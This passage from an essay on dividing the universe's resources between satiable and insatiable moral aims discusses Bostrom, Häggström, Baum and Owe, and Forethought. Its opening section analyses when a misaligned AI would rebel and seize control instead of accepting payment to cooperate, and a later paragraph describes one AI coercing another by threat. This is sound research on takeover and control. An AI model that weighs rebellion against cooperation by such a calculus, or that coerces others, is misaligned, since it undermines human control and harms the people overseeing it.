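where w is the AI's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how quickly the value of money levels off. They do not expect training to produce this exact function, but think that even a rough approximation would make a misaligned AI less likely to rebel.

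In the main example, α is 0.01 for wealth in dollars. The AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe, and will get nothing if it fails. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of $394 is enough, because both prizes are worth almost the maximum to the AI and the payment is slightly more likely. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the offer would have to be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the AI instead valued resources in proportion to their amount, even a fully trusted offer would have to exceed half the universe.

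More risk aversion is not always safer. If α were 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI that avoided every gamble might also be of little use to a business, which has to risk money to make a profit. Forethought answers that the risk aversion would apply to the resources the AI itself controls, and that people who are cautious with their own money still do useful work for employers.

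A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the proposal would remove early warnings, because an AI like this would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI could reveal its misalignment in return for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method fails for an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed. They hope weaker systems, or the same system at an earlier stage of training, would first help make the more powerful ones safe.

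That limitation has the same cause as the recount. With α at 0.01, an AI that has $1,000 already has 99.995% of the most value that money could give it. Another billion dollars would add less than 0.005 percentage points. Removing a 0.1% risk of losing what it has would add about 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. An AI that is nearly satisfied still has a reason to seek power if power makes its wealth more secure and the attempt carries less risk than it removes.

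## Dividing resources between limited and unlimited aims

Someone with a satiable goal needs few resources, and someone with an insatiable goal can use whatever is left, so the two can often agree on a division. Let the total resources within reach be 1, and suppose the satiable side values a share x at x/(x + 10^−8). A share of 10^−5 gives it 99.9% of its maximum value and leaves the other side 99.999% of the resources.

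If the two sides fought for the whole with even chances, each could expect about half of what it wanted. The satiable side would get that much from a share of only 10^−8, so it would accept a very small share to avoid the fight. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose a fair deal, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Here it gives the satiable side a share of about 10^−4, and both sides get about 99.99% of their maximum.

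Two maximisers who want different things have no such deal. Any galaxy one gains is lost to the other, so an even split is worth no more to either of them than an even chance of getting everything. They still have a reason to avoid war, which would destroy resources that both could use.

The satiable side in this example wants a lot. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a share of 10^−5 is 200,000 of them. People who would be content with common-sense utopia around a single star would need far less.

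### A galaxy for humanity

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that works out what is morally right and then does it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then turn everything it could reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for producing pleasure. He admits that people who prefer this do not put morality above everything else, but he thinks they can still give it great weight.

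Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He imagines Bostrom choosing between the two plans as he finishes programming the AI. The plans differ only in what happens to the Milky Way, so the other galaxies should not affect how we judge his choice. The preserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings when 10^45 even happier ones could have lived there. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than anything anyone has ever done. Häggström compares the appeal to all the pleasure elsewhere to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but denies that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

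This is an argument from separability, so a supporter of the total view can hardly reject it. The comparison with murder is less convincing, because the full conversion, not the preserve, would kill people. Anyone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the results has a good reason to want a preserve. But that reason supports only a preserve large enough for the people who already exist. The Solar System would be more than enough for them, so keeping the galaxy's other hundred billion stars requires a different argument.

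In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström calls Bostrom's compromise "astonishing". He points out that the designers have this choice only if a superintelligence could know the true morality without being compelled to follow it. Otherwise the AI would convert the Milky Way too, whatever its designers had asked for.

Bostrom's appeal to fractions makes more sense if the preserve is part of a settlement between parties who disagree. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom discuss such a settlement, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources and still gives both sides most of what they want. They argue that it would be worth reducing each group's chance of getting everything to make this division more likely.

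### Earth and the rest of the cosmos

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe but can't do moral reasoning for itself. They suggest asking it to preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life that already exists, and to optimise everything else for some conception of moral value. They leave open where the boundary should be, what to optimise beyond it and how people should live inside it. (The journal *Futures* published a version in April 2026, which Baum, in *Publications*, lists under his name alone.)

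The plan appeals partly as insurance. If the optimisation goes wrong and fills the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth will survive as long as the boundary holds. The plan might also prevent a war, perhaps a nuclear one, over whether to build a technology that might replace humanity, because people would have less to fight about if it left Earth alone. Baum and Owe add that the division could even be the best possible outcome, if preserving Earth were worth more than transforming it and transforming lifeless planets were worth more than preserving them.

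If the genie converted a thousand galaxies outside the boundary and then discovered a better design, replacing its earlier creations would raise the same problem as replacing humans. Baum and Owe suggest leaving them in place and using the new design only further out, so that the cosmos ends up as a series of rings around the Earth. People who disagree about what to optimise could each take a slice of the cosmos, and any inhabited planets could have their own preserves.

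All these arrangements give up some value by the standards of a strict maximiser. Baum and Owe accept this and say they can't definitively refute the case for optimising everything, including the Earth.

### What the two sides could trade

Bostrom and the genie's owners decide for everyone, whereas Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines what people with different moral views might agree to if each group controlled some resources. Its main example is a society in which most people would be content with common-sense utopia and a smaller group holds the total view. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies.

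This could work even if the minority starts with very little. Suppose it owns 1% of every galaxy. It could offer to trade its share of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy. The majority would give up resources it has almost no use for, and the minority would end up with about a hundred times as much as before.

Toby Ord calls such exchanges moral trade, and they can also happen without dividing territory. If one person cares most about recycling and another about litter, the first can stop dropping litter in return for the second starting to recycle, and both will think the world is better. People can sometimes use the same resources for two aims at once. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create people who are both blissful and wise.

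Forethought expects much less from trade between two groups that both value resources in proportion to the amount they get, because the best use of a galaxy for one group is probably close to worthless to the other. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

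If the correct moral view is insatiable, its supporters might therefore end up with little more than their original share. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims at the time of the bargaining, about one in 100 of the people with insatiable aims will be altruistic. The others might want to live as long as possible, or to own galaxies as collectibles.

### The same split inside one person

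An individual who is unsure which theory is right faces a similar problem. Someone who follows only the theory they find most likely would ignore the others even if they were just 51% confident in it. The usual alternative is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and average the theories' scores for each option, weighted by confidence in each theory.

Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that this method favours the total view and critical-level views when enough lives are at stake, even if the person using it has little confidence in them. Suppose a planner is 99% confident in the average view and 1% confident in the total view. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 50. One plan would raise them all to 60, and another would leave them at 50 and add 10^15 people at 40.

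To compare the theories, we can set their scales so that the first plan is worth 100 billion units on both. On the average view, the second plan is about as bad as the first is good, because it lowers the average from 50 to almost 40. On the total view, the second plan is worth 4 × 10^16 units. Weighted by the planner's one per cent confidence in the total view, that is 400 trillion units, so the second plan wins easily. It would still win if that confidence were only one in 100,000, because the value at stake grows with the number of people on the total view but not on the average view.

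The value assigned by critical-level views also grows with population size, so the total view does not necessarily outweigh them. Someone who gives equal weight to the total view and a view with a critical level of 10 will act as if the critical level were 5. They would then treat an enormous population in which everyone has welfare 3 as a disaster, although it would be good on the total view.

The calculation depends on how the planner converts one theory's units into another's. One alternative is to normalise the theories by scoring each theory's worst option 0 and its best 1. Another is Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to the planner's confidence in it, then bargain and vote.

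The table applies these methods to the division of resources. The planner is 99% confident in the satiable theory from the first example and 1% confident in the total view. On the common scale, using the whole universe as the total view recommends is worth a trillion times the satiable theory's maximum. For the parliament, the table uses the Nash solution weighted by confidence, with both theories scoring 0 if the delegates fail to agree.

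| Method | Share for the satiable aim | Satiable theory's score | Total view's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier theory | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Expected value on a common scale | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Expected value with equal ranges | 0.1% | 99.999% | 99.9% |
| Parliament with Nash bargaining | 0.1% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Maximising expected value on a common scale doesn't leave even one star system for the theory the planner is almost sure is true. The last two methods also give nearly everything to the total view, but this makes very little difference to how well the satiable theory's aims are met. These two methods provide the best support for Bostrom's remark about fractions. If a planner is unsure of the total view and measures that view's losses as a share of its own range, preserving one galaxy loses almost nothing. Häggström's objection assumes that hedonistic utilitarianism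 is true and counts the beings who will never exist.

If theories are scaled to have equal ranges, the scaling depends on which options are available. Learning that the universe is larger therefore reduces the total view's influence over ordinary choices, as Moorhouse and MacAskill complained. A single extreme option can also determine a theory's whole range. Partly for this reason, MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord prefer in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) to give theories the same variance across options, though this still depends on which options are listed.

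The Nash solution needs no common scale, since multiplying all of one theory's scores by a trillion doesn't change the result. For the same reason, it can't account for differences in stakes, such as trillions of lives under one theory and a small inconvenience under another. The result also depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If a random delegate then decides, the expected outcome without a deal is 99% of the satiable theory's maximum and 1% of the total view's. Both theories would do better under any division that gave the satiable theory more than about a millionth of the resources and less than 99%, so the planner still has to choose among almost all the possible divisions.

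### Where bargains fail

Each side needs a reason to keep a bargain. If a maximiser already controls everything, giving away a share of 10^−5 is worthwhile if it removes more than a one-in-100,000 chance of losing the whole, so it can make sense to give a share even to a weak opponent. But if the opponent is powerless, the maximiser gains nothing by giving it anything. The same problem arises after a fair division, because one side then owns 99.999% of everything and could easily take the rest. Forethought hopes that superintelligent systems will make contracts impossible to break. Without such contracts or a similar safeguard, the satiable side needs far more power than its share of the resources would give it.

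If very few people hold power, some moral views may have nobody to bargain for them. A majority can also prevent trade by banning things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly.

Threats are another danger. Häggström describes an AI with the goal of preserving ecosystems that captures a weaker AI with the goal of making paperclips. The stronger AI offers to maintain 10^17 paperclips if the weaker one switches to preserving ecosystems. If the weaker AI refuses, the stronger one will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The weaker AI gives in, because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that an agent might resist if it followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

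A threat can do enormous damage if the victim refuses and the other side carries it out. Suppose the victim believes that resources used for torture do 1,000 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. Someone who spent 0.1% of the universe's resources on torture would cancel out the good of all the rest. Forethought concludes that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to such threats, and that preventing them is worth a lot of effort. Tobias Baumann has proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal", such as preventing the existence of some harmless object. If the AI gives this goal as much weight as its real ones, an extortionist has reason to threaten to make the object rather than to hurt anyone.

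Even without threats, one side may care about what happens in the other's share. A person whose aim is that nobody should be tortured can't achieve it by controlling a galaxy of her own. If the other side uses a millionth of its resources in ways that cause terrible suffering, that amounts to a tenth of her side's entire share of 10^−5. She could offer to give up some of her share in return for a ban. A civilisation that wants pleasure should agree readily, since it has little use for suffering, but enforcing the ban would require inspecting billions of galaxies.

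Some aims rule out any division of resources. People who think that nobody should alter the natural cosmos can't accept a plan to transform nearly all of it. Some environmental philosophers see value in the processes that shape lifeless worlds, and think it would be parochial to impose Earth's values on them. Baum and Owe reply that Earth, with all its life, is clearly better than a dead planet, so it seems good to make dead planets more like it. This is an argument for overruling preservationists rather than trading with them. A preservationist who wanted only some galaxies left alone could still agree to a division.

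Finally, two sides can want very little but want the same thing. If two groups each need Jerusalem to themselves, offering one of them distant galaxies may not settle the dispute. A commenter on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* is more hopeful about ordinary rivalry. People might trade vast amounts of computing power for land in the most interesting places on Earth, but the sellers could then use that computing power for something else. Such a trade is possible only if the owner is willing to sell.

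### Leaving the purpose open

If nobody knows which aims are right, people could put off the decision. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then spend a long period, which he calls the long reflection, working out what to aim for. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested an "AI nanny" that would oversee a similar delay. MacAskill calls the intermediate goal "viatopia", a term introduced in Forethought's January 2026 note. It means a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would keep the risk of catastrophe low, allow many moral views to flourish and make collective decisions well.

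*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests practical steps such as a temporary ban on claiming or settling other worlds, and major treaties about space or the rights of digital beings that lapse unless governments renew them. As in Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety, a maximiser loses very little by waiting, but people alive today could lose much more.

A pause also needs someone to enforce it, because a single group that left early could claim most of the galaxies. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make every future century 5% less valuable by limiting diversity and freedom. The expected value of the future would be 95% of its potential with this government, compared with 99% without it. A government able to stop everyone from leaving the Solar System might have similar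 faults, and it might not step down when the reflection was over.

People may also still disagree after reflecting for a very long time. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions and are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even if everyone became a utilitarian, they would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which kinds of mind produce most of it. It is hard to see why everyone would reach the same answers if there are no objective moral truths, and if there are such truths, they may seem so alien that people choose to ignore them. People could therefore need to bargain almost as much after a long reflection as before it.

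Supporters can reply that reflection can be useful without producing agreement, because it could eliminate factual mistakes and give people time to discover new trades. Baum and Owe think postponement may have some merit, but they point out that philosophers have studied ethics for millennia without reaching a consensus. At some point people will have to act while still uncertain, even if they decide to leave the cosmos alone.

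A period of reflection can't be completely neutral either. People will go on having children and may create digital minds, so someone has to decide how many of each to allow and whether they can vote. If one group grows a thousand times faster than the others, it could control the final decision just by outnumbering them.

Waiting can also make a bargain harder to reach. Suppose a woman with a share x of the resources values a comfortable life at x/(x + 10^−8) and filling the universe with temples at x. Complete comfort is then worth as much to her as a whole universe of temples. She bargains with a maximiser who has no use for temples, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives her about 0.17% of the resources, because comfort accounts for nearly all of what she stands to gain. If they wait until she is already comfortable, she has only temples left to bargain for,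 and the Nash solution gives her half.

This is a reason to settle the satiable claims early and leave the rest open. Governments could agree now that everyone will have enough and that Earth will remain a home for the life already on it, without deciding what to do with other galaxies. They would still have to say who "everyone" includes, because no fixed amount of resources would be enough for a population that keeps growing.
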